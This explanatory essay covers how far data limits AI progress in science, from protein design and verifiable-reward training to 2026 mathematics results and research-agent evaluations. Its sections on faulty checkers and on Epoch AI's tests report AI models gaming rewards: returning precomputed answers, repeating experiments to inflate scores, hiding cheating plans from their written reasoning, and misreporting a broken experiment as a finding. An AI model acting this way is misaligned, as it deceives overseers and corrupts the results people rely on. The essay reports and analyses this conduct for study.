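In 2025, the British government put an initial £8 million into a narrower project, OpenBind, at the Diamond Light Source, an X-ray facility near Oxford. OpenBind aims to collect 500,000 structures of proteins with drug-like molecules attached within five years, about twenty times as many as researchers had produced in the previous fifty years. The cost per structure can be low because robots soak many crystals of the same protein, each in a different candidate molecule, so the results will cover many molecules but relatively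 few proteins. The European Union started a programme called RAISE in November 2025, with €107 million for AI in science, including work on data and computing.

### A general model designs proteins

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a test of whether a general model can use such specialised knowledge. GPT-6.2 designed small proteins, each meant to bind to one of five human proteins involved in disease. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding for all five. For one target, the model first suggested how the target and the new protein might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore suitable shapes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026).

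*OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 35 of the 322 protein designs made and tested by a partner laboratory bound their targets, or 10.9%. One target accounted for 18 of the successes and another for only one. GPT-6.2 chose the three-dimensional shapes, but a specialised model called SolubleMPNN chose the amino acids. Two other models, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, selected which designs to test. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported a 19% success rate, though on different targets.

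GPT-6 models did better when they started from a known structure and only had to write a new sequence. In one such test, 128 of 182 redesigned antibody fragments still bound their target. The models did badly at AlphaFold's task, predicting a protein's structure from its sequence. OpenAI's best internal model averaged 0.38 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and a score below 0.5 usually means the overall shape is wrong. ESMFold2, from the research organisation Biohub, scored 0.93.

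General models may get further by running specialised models than by replacing them. In August 2026, Anthropic asked Claude to design binding proteins and let it choose and operate existing design programs. According to *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026), two outside companies tested the results and found that 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound, with at least one success for 14 of 15 targets. The targets differed from OpenAI's, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

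Both experiments suggest that a general model doesn't have to be pretrained on every scientific archive, because it can plan the work and use a program trained on the right data to predict structures. But those programs exist because biologists spent fifty years filling the Protein Data Bank. Nobody has had the data to build an equivalent program that predicts whether the battery group's electrolyte will crack after 800 charges, so even a better general model would have no such program to use.

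Binding is also only the first step towards a medicine. The tests did not show whether the proteins are safe or do anything useful in the body. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* similarly warns, about an earlier model trained on protein data, that better scores on computer tests may not mean better results in the laboratory.

### Experiments that take time

More robots can run more experiments at once, but they can't make each one finish sooner. Bacteria can double every 20 minutes, but many human cells take about a day, and small lumps of lab-grown brain tissue need months to mature. A study of ageing in mice takes two to three years.

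Engineers can speed up some tests by making conditions harsher. The rates of many chemical reactions are proportional to e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy barrier, T is the absolute temperature and k is a constant. If the barrier is 0.5 electronvolts, a battery ages about six times faster at 55°C than at 25°C, so a test at 55°C can reproduce ten years of storage at 25°C in about 20 months. This works only if the same reaction causes the damage at both temperatures; otherwise, the test measures the wrong kind of failure.

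A model can sometimes predict the result of a long test from its early measurements. In 2019, Kristen Severson and colleagues used data from a lithium-ion battery's first 100 charges to predict how many charges it would survive, with an average error of 9%. They first had to run 124 batteries to failure, which took more than 2,000 charges for some. Someone would have to collect such data again for a new type of solid electrolyte that fails in a different way.

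Clinical trials are limited by the number of patients as well as by time. Suppose a drug causes a dangerous reaction in one patient in 10,000. In a trial with 3,000 patients, there is a 74% chance that nobody has the reaction (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰). A trial needs about 30,000 patients for a 95% chance of at least one case. If the reaction appears only after five years of treatment, all 30,000 have to take the drug for that long.

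## Practice on problems whose answers can be checked

A computer can check a program or a mathematical proof far faster than anyone can finish a clinical trial, so a model can practise writing programs and proofs millions of times. This practice is a form of reinforcement learning in which the developer supplies problems and a checker, a program that scores the model's attempts. The model can therefore learn a method that nobody has recorded, as long as the checker can detect that the method worked.

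### From attempts to training data

Suppose the task is to write a program that calculates a pellet's conductivity from its thickness, area and resistance. The checker runs the program on measurements from several pellets whose conductivity the developer already knows. For a pellet 0.1 cm thick, with an area of 0.8 cm² and a resistance of 250 ohms, the program should return 0.0005. For one twice as thick with the same area and resistance, it should return 0.001.

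The model writes eight programs. Two pass every test and score 1, and the other six score 0. The *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) describes a method in which the training software compares each attempt with the rest of its group. A common formula subtracts the group's average score, here 0.25, from each program's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, here 0.43. Each success then gets an "advantage" of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The software adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in the successful programs more likely and those in the failures less likely.

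If all eight attempts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A model that succeeds on a quarter of its attempts has a 90% chance of getting both successes and failures in a group of eight, while one that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 0.8% chance.

A few test cases can't establish that a theorem holds for every number, so mathematics needs a different kind of check. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its software checks every step. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says the main reason to use Lean is Mathlib, its large library of verified mathematics.

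For example, a model might have to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, a number is even if it equals some number added to itself. The proof starts from a = m + m and b = n + n, and the model has to supply a number that gives a + b when added to itself. If the model supplies m + n, Lean can confirm the equation and accept the proof. If it supplies m × n, the check fails and the attempt scores 0.

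OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) describes an early model that learned this way. Each new proof became training data, which helped the model prove harder statements. With the same compute, alternating between search and training worked much better than search alone, according to *OpenAI solves some formal math olympiad problems*.

### What practice still needs from outside

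A model with random weights would almost never write a working program, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. Pretraining on human text raises the success rate enough for practice to begin. In early 2025, DeepSeek started with a pretrained model that scored 15.6% on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and raised this to 71% with reinforcement learning alone.

Researchers disagree about whether practice adds new abilities or makes existing ones more dependable. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues found that when models had hundreds of attempts at each problem, the pretrained models solved at least as many problems as the versions trained further with reinforcement learning. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia then trained a model for much longer, on 136,000 varied problems, and reported that it solved some tasks on which the original model failed every time.

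Rulin Shao and colleagues found that training one model with random scores raised its result on a mathematics test by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct scores. Random scores did little for models from other families. Some of the gain in such experiments therefore comes from bringing out habits the model already had.

The problems must also be the right difficulty. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google agent that plays video games. Contractors suggested most of its practice tasks, and the developers dropped any that a person couldn't complete within a time limit. *Learning on the Job* (2025) assembled about 265,000 tasks and let a model practise on those most relevant to the problems it was about to face. This raised a small model's success rate on the 2025 AIME about 1.8-fold.

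The third requirement is a reliable checker. *Learning on the Job* excludes coding tasks with fewer than five tests. For tasks on a computer screen, *UI-Mate* (2026) requires the checker to give 0 in the starting state and 1 in a correctly finished state. For example, if the task is to delete three rows from a spreadsheet, the checker must give 0 before any change is made and 1 when only those rows have been deleted. A checker that meets both conditions can still misjudge other outcomes, such as deletion of the whole sheet, so a second stage stress-tests and repairs it.

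### Turning the internet into tasks

Software projects are a convenient source of tasks because many already include tests. For SWE-smith (2025), John Yang and colleagues took 128 public projects, introduced errors into working code, and kept the errors that made at least one test fail. This produced about 50,000 tasks, and each has a known solution because the original code passed the tests.

Most technical writing has no such tests. *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis* (2026) lists several ways to deal with this. For example, General-Reasoner collected about 230,000 questions with short answers from the web and trained a small model to judge whether an answer matches the reference answer.

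*Golden Goose* (2026) makes multiple-choice questions from ordinary text. A language model hides a key step in a passage and writes plausible wrong alternatives. From a textbook passage on conductivity, it might hide "multiply the resistance by the area" and offer "divide the resistance by the area" as a wrong answer. The method produced more than 700,000 tasks in mathematics, programming and science. Small models that had stopped improving on existing tasks began to improve again when trained on the new ones. However, choosing the right step from a list is easier than thinking of it, and if the textbook contains a mistake, the answer marked correct may be wrong.

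A model can even practise without questions. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a model reasons about a passage and predicts what comes next, and another model judges whether the prediction matches the real text. This training raised a small model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions by about eight points.

Developers can also turn laboratory records into practice problems. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse trained a chemistry model called ether0 on about 640,000 problems based on experimental data. It did better than the leading general models of the time at designing molecules, though the checks covered only properties that someone had measured or a program could calculate.

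Google DeepMind translated about a million math problems into some 80 million Lean statements for AlphaProof. Many translations were inaccurate, but the model can still practice on an inaccurate statement by trying to prove or disprove it.

| System | Source of the tasks | Number of tasks | How answers are checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Mathematics problems | about 80 million | Lean |
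| *Golden Goose* | Textbooks and web text | more than 700,000 | Comparison with the hidden step |
| ether0 | Chemistry data | about 640,000 | Measurements and chemistry software |
| General-Reasoner | Questions on the web | about 230,000 | A small model compares answers |
| SWE-smith | 128 software projects | about 50,000 | The projects' own tests |

Practice provides far less new information than the number of tokens it produces would suggest. If a model makes 16 attempts at each of 700,000 tasks and writes 5,000 tokens per attempt, it produces 56 billion tokens, nearly as many as SciLaD's 11 million papers contain. But a pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, so the 11.2 million scores carry at most 1.4 megabytes in total.

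Translating the whole mathematical literature into Lean would turn every published theorem into a checkable task. *FLT* (Xena, September 2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, reported that an Anthropic model had translated a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort but warns that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage.

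### The mathematics results of 2026

AI has improved quickly at mathematics. *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad* (Yousefzadeh and Cao, 2024) noted that Lean proofs were available for only 7 of the 20 olympiad problems in a standard test set. In July 2025, an OpenAI model solved five of that year's six olympiad problems, writing its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and longer computation rather than methods specific to mathematics (quoted on Simon Willison's blog). That same month, the mathematician Daniel Litt listed unclear rewards and a lack of training data among the likely obstacles to AI doing high-quality research (quoted in Willison, 2025).

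By August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had reported new results on ten long-standing problems. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems its model had failed to solve.

OpenAI gave that figure with its next release. On 6 October, it posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

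*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27%. The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. One paper proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. A mathematician quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) thought a person who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal". AI has since proved the full Riemann hypothesis, and Губайловский, in *Как машины научились доказывать теоремы и навсегда изменили математику*, says mathematicians trusted Lean to check the proof.

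About 45% of the 722 papers OpenAI released came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). In about 38 of 290 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and sometimes it covered only intermediate results. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code. A sign error in one had undermined the other two, which depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

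These results show that a model can go beyond the human record. Nobody had solved the problems, so the model could not have copied the solutions from its training data. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples to conjectures, so the model did more than search for exceptions. The model still relied heavily on earlier work. Leech and colleagues note that the zeta function paper's stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible.

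The results can't show how much the model learned from practice, because OpenAI has not disclosed the training data. The model may have learned mainly from checked attempts, from the mathematical literature, or from solutions that OpenAI paid mathematicians to write. Measuring each source's contribution would require training similar models without it. OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a mathematicians' advisory group had already asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use.

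Mathematics is also unusual because a proof needs no new measurements. The battery group can't deduce from existing theorems whether its pellet will crack.

### How far the skill carries over

In 2025, Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues used 92,000 checkable tasks in six fields to test whether practice in one field improves models in others. Models improved at mathematics, code and science questions even when they practised in other fields. They improved at logic puzzles, simulation and tables only when they practised in the same field. The researchers explained the difference by saying that pretraining data contain much more mathematics, code and science. If so, practice transfers least to work that people have seldom recorded, where transfer would be most useful for research.

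The training method also matters. In 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 models and found that most of the ones that had improved at mathematics gained little in other areas. They then trained one model on mathematics alone, using either reinforcement learning or imitation of worked solutions. Reinforcement learning preserved or improved the model's other abilities, while imitation often damaged them.

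For laboratory science, the evidence comes mostly from written questions. In a 2025 test on troubleshooting virology experiments, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, compared with 22.1% for expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. The result is impressive because some of this knowledge is hard to find in papers. But o3 may have learned it from pretraining rather than from practice on mathematics and code, and the test didn't involve handling any equipment. General reasoning also didn't make up for missing specialist training in predicting protein structures, where ESMFold2 did far better than OpenAI's models.

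In engineering design, direct practice has helped more than general skill. In 2025, Toby Simonds had language models design rockets and gave them the results of flight simulations. The leading general models had basic engineering knowledge, but they were poor at improving their designs and levelled off below human experts. A model with only 7 billion parameters that practised in the simulator outperformed both the general models and the experts. Today's general models might do much better, though, and a real rocket can fail in ways the simulator leaves out.

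No simulator exists for testing research judgement, so in 2025 Shashwat Goel and colleagues built a substitute from papers. One model extracted a research goal and criteria for a good plan from each paper. They then trained a second model to write plans for the goals, using a fixed copy of it to grade the plans against the criteria. Machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of goals. Training on plans in one field also improved plans in others. This is some evidence that judgement can transfer between fields, though the experts rated the plans without anyone carrying them out.

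### Slow, costly and disputed outcomes

A modest course of practice might be eight attempts at each of 10,000 tasks, or 80,000 attempts in total. At the A-Lab's rate of 355 recipes in 17 days, that many attempts at making ceramics would take more than ten years. More laboratories could share the work, but each would add to the cost.

Long projects also make it hard to tell which decisions were good. If a two-year project fails, a single score of 0 doesn't show whether the idea was bad or someone set the furnace wrongly in the third month. Developers can score intermediate steps, but then someone has to decide what counts as a good step.

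Experts often disagree about the quality of research. In 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, sent 882 papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. Even in mathematics, experts can take time to decide whether a proof written in ordinary language is correct. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the company's attempts at ten research problems and acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. OpenAI at first thought one of its proofs was probably correct, but changed its mind after outside experts examined it.

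### When the checker is wrong

Reinforcement learning favours whatever scores well, including answers that exploit a fault in the checker. If the conductivity task had only the first test, a program that ignored its inputs and always returned 0.0005 would get full marks.

Leading models have learned much cleverer tricks. In 2025, the evaluation organisation METR reported that o3 had tried to cheat in about 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks. In one run, it was supposed to write a fast program, but it found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated and returned that instead. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues changed coding tests to contradict the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time in one version.

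Punishing a model for planning to cheat can make the cheating harder to detect. When OpenAI researchers tried this in 2025, the model learned to leave the plan out of its written reasoning but kept cheating.

Getting a wrong proof past Lean is far harder, but someone still has to state the theorem correctly. Xena gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of that statement can pass, so a model would waste its attempts. A mistake that makes a statement trivially true is worse, because the model gets credit for a trivial proof. Checking that a statement is right can also be laborious. The statement of one major theorem about finite groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully.

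Checks on laboratory results are easier to fool. Chemists dispute the results of the A-Lab's software, for example, and a model that practised against it might learn to make powders that the software misidentifies.

### Science itself as a training environment

Some researchers want to go further and let models practise on science as a whole. shash42 argues in *Scientific discovery as a training environment for Superintelligence* that this could take over from pretraining on the internet as the main source of general ability. Science requires curiosity, long-term planning, reasoning under uncertainty and learning from few examples, so a model that practised it would have to develop all of these. The literature contains a huge amount of material, and findings are often easier to verify than to discover.

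The essay also explains why predicting the text of papers isn't enough. A paper's abstract already states the main findings, so a model needs little ingenuity to predict the rest.

The essay itself lists several serious obstacles. Nobody has a general way to turn the literature into training environments, and simulations can't replace most experiments. Even research that runs entirely on computers would need many times more compute than developers now have, and the results would arrive late. The claim that findings are easy to verify is also too general, because confirming that a battery survives a thousand charges can take as long as the first test.

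Developers can avoid waiting for new experiments by hiding a published result and asking the model to predict it. But published results are biased toward success. By Chauhan's figures for psychology, a model that always predicted success would score about 92% without learning which ideas are true. Developers would get less biased answers from replications, or from laboratories that record every failure.

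## How much data it takes to learn research

A doctoral student learns to do research from a few hundred papers, some advice and perhaps a dozen projects, several of which fail. Current AI systems usually need far more examples to learn a skill. Whether there is enough data to teach them science therefore depends partly on their sample efficiency, meaning how little data they need to learn.

### What a scientist hears and reads

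Using all-day recordings from American homes, Jill Gilkerson and colleagues found in 2017 that small children heard about 12,000 words a day from adults. At that rate, a person would hear about 120 million words by the age of 28, when many scientists are finishing a doctorate. Adults read non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, according to Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of reading research. Reading for two hours a day from the age of eight to 28 would add about 210 million words, for a total of about 330 million words, or roughly 410 million tokens.

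DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens, about 80,000 times the human figure. The human figure is rough, but no plausible correction would make the two comparable. Someone who heard speech at 150 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would hear only 1.8 billion tokens by the age of 28.

Comparing pretraining with childhood alone may be unfair, because evolution had already spent hundreds of millions of years shaping the brain. But the human genome has only about 3 billion letters, which at two bits each can hold at most 750 megabytes. That is the size of about 190 million tokens of plain text, and none of it is knowledge of chemistry. So evolution can't have supplied much of what a scientist knows, though it may have supplied a very good way of learning. AI developers would have to find an equally good one, and nobody knows how hard that is.

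People also learn through their senses. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Over 28 years of waking hours, that is about 740 terabytes, more than five times the size of DeepSeek's training text. Most of this data is repetitive, though, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next. People can also become scientists without sight. Geerat Vermeij, blind since the age of three, became a leading expert on shells by studying them with his fingers. His example doesn't show how much people learn from handling objects that they couldn't learn from text.

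The third difference is that a language model learns a broader range of things than a person does, including dozens of languages, tax law and recipes. A developer who wanted a model only for battery chemistry could leave most of that out. In the BabyLM contest of 2023, entrants trained models on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child encounters by the age of 13. On a test of grammar, the best entry did about as well as a model trained on trillions of words. But grammar is easier to learn from a small amount of text than most technical skills are, because every sentence is an example of it. Breadth probably explains part of why models need more text than people, but nobody has published a model that does research well after training on only as much text as a person encounters.

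### The dispute over biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 forecast started from a comparison with the brain, so she called its method "biological anchors". Her colleague Joseph Carlsmith had estimated that the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations a second. Cotra asked how much data and compute it would take to train a network of that size with existing methods. In the Future of Life Institute interview, she said the result was in principle an upper bound, since someone might find a more efficient way to build transformative AI. She treated it as a median anyway, because earlier forecasts of this kind had tended to be too optimistic.

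In online discussions in 2021, critics objected that the report treated compute in detail but largely assumed that suitable datasets and training environments would appear. They thought past successes such as machine translation were misleading, since researchers had chosen to work on translation partly because people had already translated millions of documents. They also pointed out that nobody could tell in advance whether a dataset contained enough to teach a skill. For example, some physics textbooks print answers to exercises at the back. A model would predict those pages better if it learned to do the exercises, but the world's textbooks might hold too few examples to teach it how.

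The critics also thought the comparison with humans didn't help, because a transformer given one childhood's worth of experience can't develop general intelligence from it the way an infant's brain can.

Defenders of the report replied that compute was the scarcer input at the time, and that developers would put their money and effort into data once compute became plentiful. Developers could then record researchers at work, design products that collect data, and use AI to find and clean more of it. The defenders thought science and engineering were especially suited to this because so much of the work leaves digital records. But even some people who trusted the report's forecasts thought the missing datasets were one of the best objections to it.

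The defenders have been right about where the money would go and about textbook exercises, and models now solve research problems in mathematics. The critics' doubts have held up better for laboratory work, where the digital record is less complete.

### Why slow results make training expensive

The report did account for one data problem, the task horizon, which is the time between starting a task and being able to tell whether it was done well. When a model predicts the next word, the prediction can be checked at once. Cotra thought a really useful AI would also have to learn new things as it worked, as people do. It might explore an unfamiliar system for several hours and then use what it discovered. Training an AI to do this produces a result only at the end of each exploration.

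Suppose a model needs a million lessons, and each lesson requires one result. If a result arrives every second, the lessons take less than 12 days. If a result arrives every hour, they take about 114 years. If each result comes from a two-week research project, they take about 38,000 years of work.

A million two-week projects is a realistic number, since recent practice sets in science and mathematics contain hundreds of thousands of tasks or more. If the projects ran entirely on computers, 38,000 copies of a model could finish them in a year, or sooner if the model worked faster than a person. Projects that need a furnace would also need 38,000 furnaces. A doctoral student could fit only about 130 such projects into five years. An AI that learned as efficiently as the student would need one laboratory bench for a few years, rather than 38,000 benches.

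Cotra called it a naive guess that training time grows in proportion to the horizon. Even in 2020, she thought developers might combine systems trained on short tasks to do longer ones. By 2022, she had relaxed the assumption further, because programmers produce a great deal of data in their normal jobs and tests quickly show whether code works. An AI might therefore become an excellent programmer by seeing far more code than any person has, without being good at learning unfamiliar things.

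Such an AI could speed up AI research. If transformative AI were ten years of research away, a system that made the research ten times faster would cut that to one year. This possible speedup was the biggest reason Cotra moved her forecast earlier. It makes learning new skills less important at the start, but only if software is the main constraint on AI research.

### METR's measurements of long tasks

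The research organisation METR has measured how long a task AI can complete, using the method described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts an AI agent's chance of success from that time. The agent's "time horizon" is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. This length is the time the human expert needs, and the AI may take much less time.

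Most of the tasks involve software. In the original study, METR paid people extra for speed or success and stopped them after eight hours, according to a programmer's summary, *review measuring ai ability to complete long software tasks*. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes in early 2025, and o3 reached nearly two hours a few months later. METR estimated about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 6 to 98 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it properly.

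The early part of this growth is evidence against the strict version of the task-horizon argument. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about five minutes, 150 times that of GPT-2. OpenAI trained both models almost entirely to predict the next token, with feedback on every token. GPT-4 had certainly not practised on 150 times as many minutes-long tasks as GPT-2.

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple model that could explain how this happens. If an agent has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, it has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. If training only on short tasks cuts that risk to 0.1%, the agent has an even chance of finishing a task of about 690 steps, ten times as long.

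Growth in the time horizon since 2024 is harder to interpret. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's 2026 update, estimates it at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before. Growth sped up as developers expanded reinforcement learning, which includes practice on multi-step tasks. The analysis projects that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a large share of compute. Leading developers don't publish how many long tasks they train on, so outsiders can't tell whether that number grew as fast as the horizon.

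Training on tasks similar to METR's could also raise the horizon without improving general ability as much. A commenter in *claude opus 4 5 achieves 50 time horizon*, a forum discussion, noted that METR had only 14 tasks lasting 1 to 4 hours, the range where most of the progress in 2025 occurred. Practice on hacking puzzles and machine learning code would help with tasks like these. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on about half of the tasks lasting 4 to 16 hours but only a quarter of those lasting 2 to 4 hours. With so few tasks, their subject may affect the results more than their length does.

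For software, then, training examples don't seem to need to grow in proportion to the length of the task. The evidence that this also holds for a battery project is weaker. Fewer careless mistakes would help there, but the hardest decision may be which compound to try, and the consequences of that choice appear months later.

### Research agents at OpenAI

AI research is the best place to look for longer and less tidy work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

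By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices customers pay. Some teams had held regular sessions to help colleagues fix failing experiments. Attendance fell as people took these problems to agents, and one team stopped holding its sessions.

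Running time alone doesn't measure useful work, so OpenAI also had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at what researchers asked. Success generally rose between January and July. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. These figures leave out tasks whose outcome was unclear, which may include some of the most research-like ones.

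OpenAI sorted the agents' output by Epoch AI's six phases of research, from deciding what to study to communicating results. Code was the largest share in January, and help with technical problems and monitoring experiments grew a lot by August. High-level planning remained a minimal share. Measuring output understates how much planning the agents did, since a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence and a program takes thousands of lines. The small share still fits OpenAI's statement that people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

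The company published newer figures in November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed, so some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. Researchers complained about the agents' judgement and credited people with a sample of ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra.

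The agents' strengths don't simply follow the supply of public data. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models. Yet public code is abundant, while records of large training runs are mostly private. OpenAI can train on its own records, but the difficulty of the task matters as well as the amount of data.

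### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has tested whether models could replace its own staff (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

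Such a score doesn't mean that 65% of the work is done. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that the models may have met the easier criteria, and that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of these results. The models did best at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

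In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of the tested models' answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In another task, Epoch AI gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its own graphic style, but the model produced a cluttered chart where a human designer drew a simple one. Epoch AI had already dropped an easier chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt.

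In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models. Again, none of the six met the staff standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of standard benchmarks. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which makes it risky to let them grade their own practice.

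### Missing data or weak learning

Some of these weaknesses, such as reusing existing ideas and missing the key findings, look like gaps in coverage, since papers leave out rejected ideas and early drafts. The cluttered chart looks more like weak learning, since the model had examples of the right style to work from. The misread experiment is a third kind of weakness, because the model failed to apply a rule it had probably seen many times in training. Checking whether a surprising result comes from a faulty setup is standard textbook advice.

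*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that partly separates these explanations. Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. In the paper's method, a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours on a graphics chip, the kind of processor used to train AI. Fable 5 achieved none of the paper's improvement, and Sol achieved at most 15% of it after adjusting for how much its method slowed training.

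Newer models still didn't match the paper's results, though they had probably learned its contents in training. GPT-6 Astra came closest by rebuilding part of the published method. Fable 5.1 tried to use the method but gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. So not knowing the idea was only part of the problem, though the paper may have left out practical details.

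Fable 5 and Sol also repeatedly ran nearly identical experiments so that a useless method would look better by chance. They wrote in their reasoning that this would inflate their scores. More examples of good research might not fix this, because the more likely cause is training that rewards high scores regardless of how a model gets them.

A developer could distinguish missing data from weak learning by training two copies of a model. One copy would get several thousand complete records of research projects, including rejected ideas and dead ends. The other would get the same amount of ordinary papers and code. If the first did much better on new projects in other fields, missing data would be a large part of the problem. If it did little better, weak learning would be the better explanation. Repeating the comparison with a hundred records, then a thousand, would show how quickly the model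 learns from them.

Two cheaper tests would help show whether a lack of examples is the problem. First, a developer could have a model attempt the same project a hundred times. If a few attempts met the expert standard, the model would already have the ability but use it unreliably, and reinforcement learning could make success more common. Second, the developer could change only the reward, so that honestly reporting failure earned more than exaggerating success. If the model then stopped exaggerating, the original reward was the cause, not a lack of examples.

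The best Claude model's average score from Epoch AI rose by 17 points between the October and November reports. That was too little time for anyone to start recording long projects and train a model on them. Anthropic may already have had such records, or it may have improved the model in another way.

### Learning within a single session

A model can also learn from what it reads while it works, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and it can need very few examples. If the battery group gives a model ten past recipes and their results, the model can use them to suggest an eleventh. In 2024, Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a dictionary and about 400 translated sentences in Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model learned to translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

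If models could learn research skills this way, developers would not have to record a thousand people in every speciality. They could put a general model in a laboratory, where it would read the notebooks and learn the rest from its own mistakes. Developers would need to pretrain the model on an enormous amount of text only once, and this step would be somewhat like the evolution of the brain.

Learning from experience seems to be harder for models than learning from a book. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test in July that uses a complex board game to measure whether models improve by attempting a difficult task. The models struggled to improve. Newer models may do better, and progress at games can be quick. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the video game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of games at its basic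 difficulty. But that gain was between successive models, so it doesn't show that any of them learned from the games it played.

Researchers also build up judgement over years, whereas a model loses what it learns in a session when the session ends, unless someone saves it as notes or uses the record for further training.

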